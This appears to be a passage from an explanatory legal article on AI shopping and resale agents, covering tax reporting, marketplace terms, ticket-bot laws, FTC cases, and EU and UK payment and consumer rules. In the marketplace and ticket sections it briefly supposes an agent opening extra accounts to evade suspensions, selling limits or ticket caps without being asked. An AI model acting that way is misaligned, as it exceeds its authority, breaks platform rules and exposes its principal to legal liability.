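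Profits are taxable whether or not the marketplace reports them. US payment platforms must report a seller to the tax authorities once sales pass both $20,000 and 200 transactions in a year. Sixty lenses at $130 would bring in $7,800, which is below the threshold, so the principal would have to keep the records, including what each lens cost. The federal INFORM Consumers Act, in force since June 2023, requires marketplaces to verify the identity of sellers who reach 200 sales and $5,000 within 12 months, but it counts only sales of new or unused goods.

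Marketplace terms can restrict resale as well as automation. Amazon bars Prime members from using their benefits to buy goods for resale. eBay lets users have more than one account, but not to get around a suspension or a selling limit. An agent told only to maximise profit might open a second account for either purpose.

### Ticket bots

US federal law goes further for concert and sports tickets. The BOTS Act of 2016 forbids bypassing the technical controls that a ticket seller uses to enforce purchase limits or its rules on the order of purchases. It also forbids anyone who took part in the violation, or should have known about it, from selling the resulting tickets. The law covers public events at venues that hold more than 200 people, so it doesn't apply to lenses or limited-edition trainers.

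Despite its name, the Act prohibits evading a ticket limit by hand as well as with a bot. An agent that buys two tickets in its principal's account, within the limit, doesn't violate the Act. If the agent opened extra accounts without being asked, the principal might be liable, but it is unclear how a court would treat the principal's lack of intent.

Enforcement has been rare. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought its first cases in January 2021, more than four years after the law passed, against three New York ticket brokers that it said had bought over 150,000 tickets. The penalties came to about $31 million, but the brokers had to pay only $3.7 million because they couldn't afford the rest. In August 2025 the FTC sued the broker Key Investment Group, alleging that it had used thousands of Ticketmaster accounts to buy nearly 380,000 tickets in about 14 months. A month later it sued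 Ticketmaster and its owner, Live Nation, alleging among other things that they had let brokers exceed ticket limits.

Goldman also raises an older case, *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), in which Ticketmaster won against a company whose software helped brokers grab scarce tickets. He asks whether the reasoning in *Amazon v. Perplexity* would now leave Ticketmaster with claims only against the brokers. Amazon could also still win on other legal grounds. Suppliers of resale agents can't assume that calling their product a tool will always protect them.

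### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive and the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the customer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. To prove that a payment was authorised, the bank must show more than that someone used the card correctly. But customers lose this protection through gross negligence, and a bank might argue that giving a card to an unreliable agent qualifies. A customer who approved a spending limit in advance has probably consented to the agent's payments within it, even for items the customer would have refused.

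Consumers who buy online from a business can usually cancel within 14 days without giving a reason, which would settle many disputes over an agent's unwanted purchase. This right doesn't cover purchases from private sellers. It also doesn't cover purchases made for a business, so the lens agent's principal would probably have to keep the unwanted lens.

But once the principal sells lenses as a business, consumers can use the same right against the principal. Even if buyers pay for return postage, as the rules allow, a return rate of about 5.5% would wipe out the expected profit in the lens example. The seller is also responsible for faults that were present at delivery. In the EU this responsibility normally lasts two years, though countries may let sellers and buyers of used goods agree on one year. In the UK the buyer has 30 days to reject a faulty item for a full refund, and can seek other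 remedies after that.

Neither the law of England and Wales nor EU law treats an AI agent as a legal person that can be held liable. In a 2025 discussion paper, *AI and the Law*, the Law Commission of England and Wales considered whether autonomous systems could leave injured people with nobody to sue. It raised legal personality for AI as one radical option but didn't recommend it. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. A new EU Product Liability Directive applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 and includes software, but it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, not the money lost when an agent pays $150 for a $100 lens.

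The EU bans businesses from reselling tickets to consumers if they used automated means to get around a purchase limit. In the UK, it has been a crime since 2018 to use software to buy more tickets than the seller allows with the aim of reselling them for profit. In the best-known British case, in 2020, a court jailed two ticket touts who had used bots and multiple identities, but prosecutors relied on fraud law instead. Like the US rules, these don't cover used lenses.
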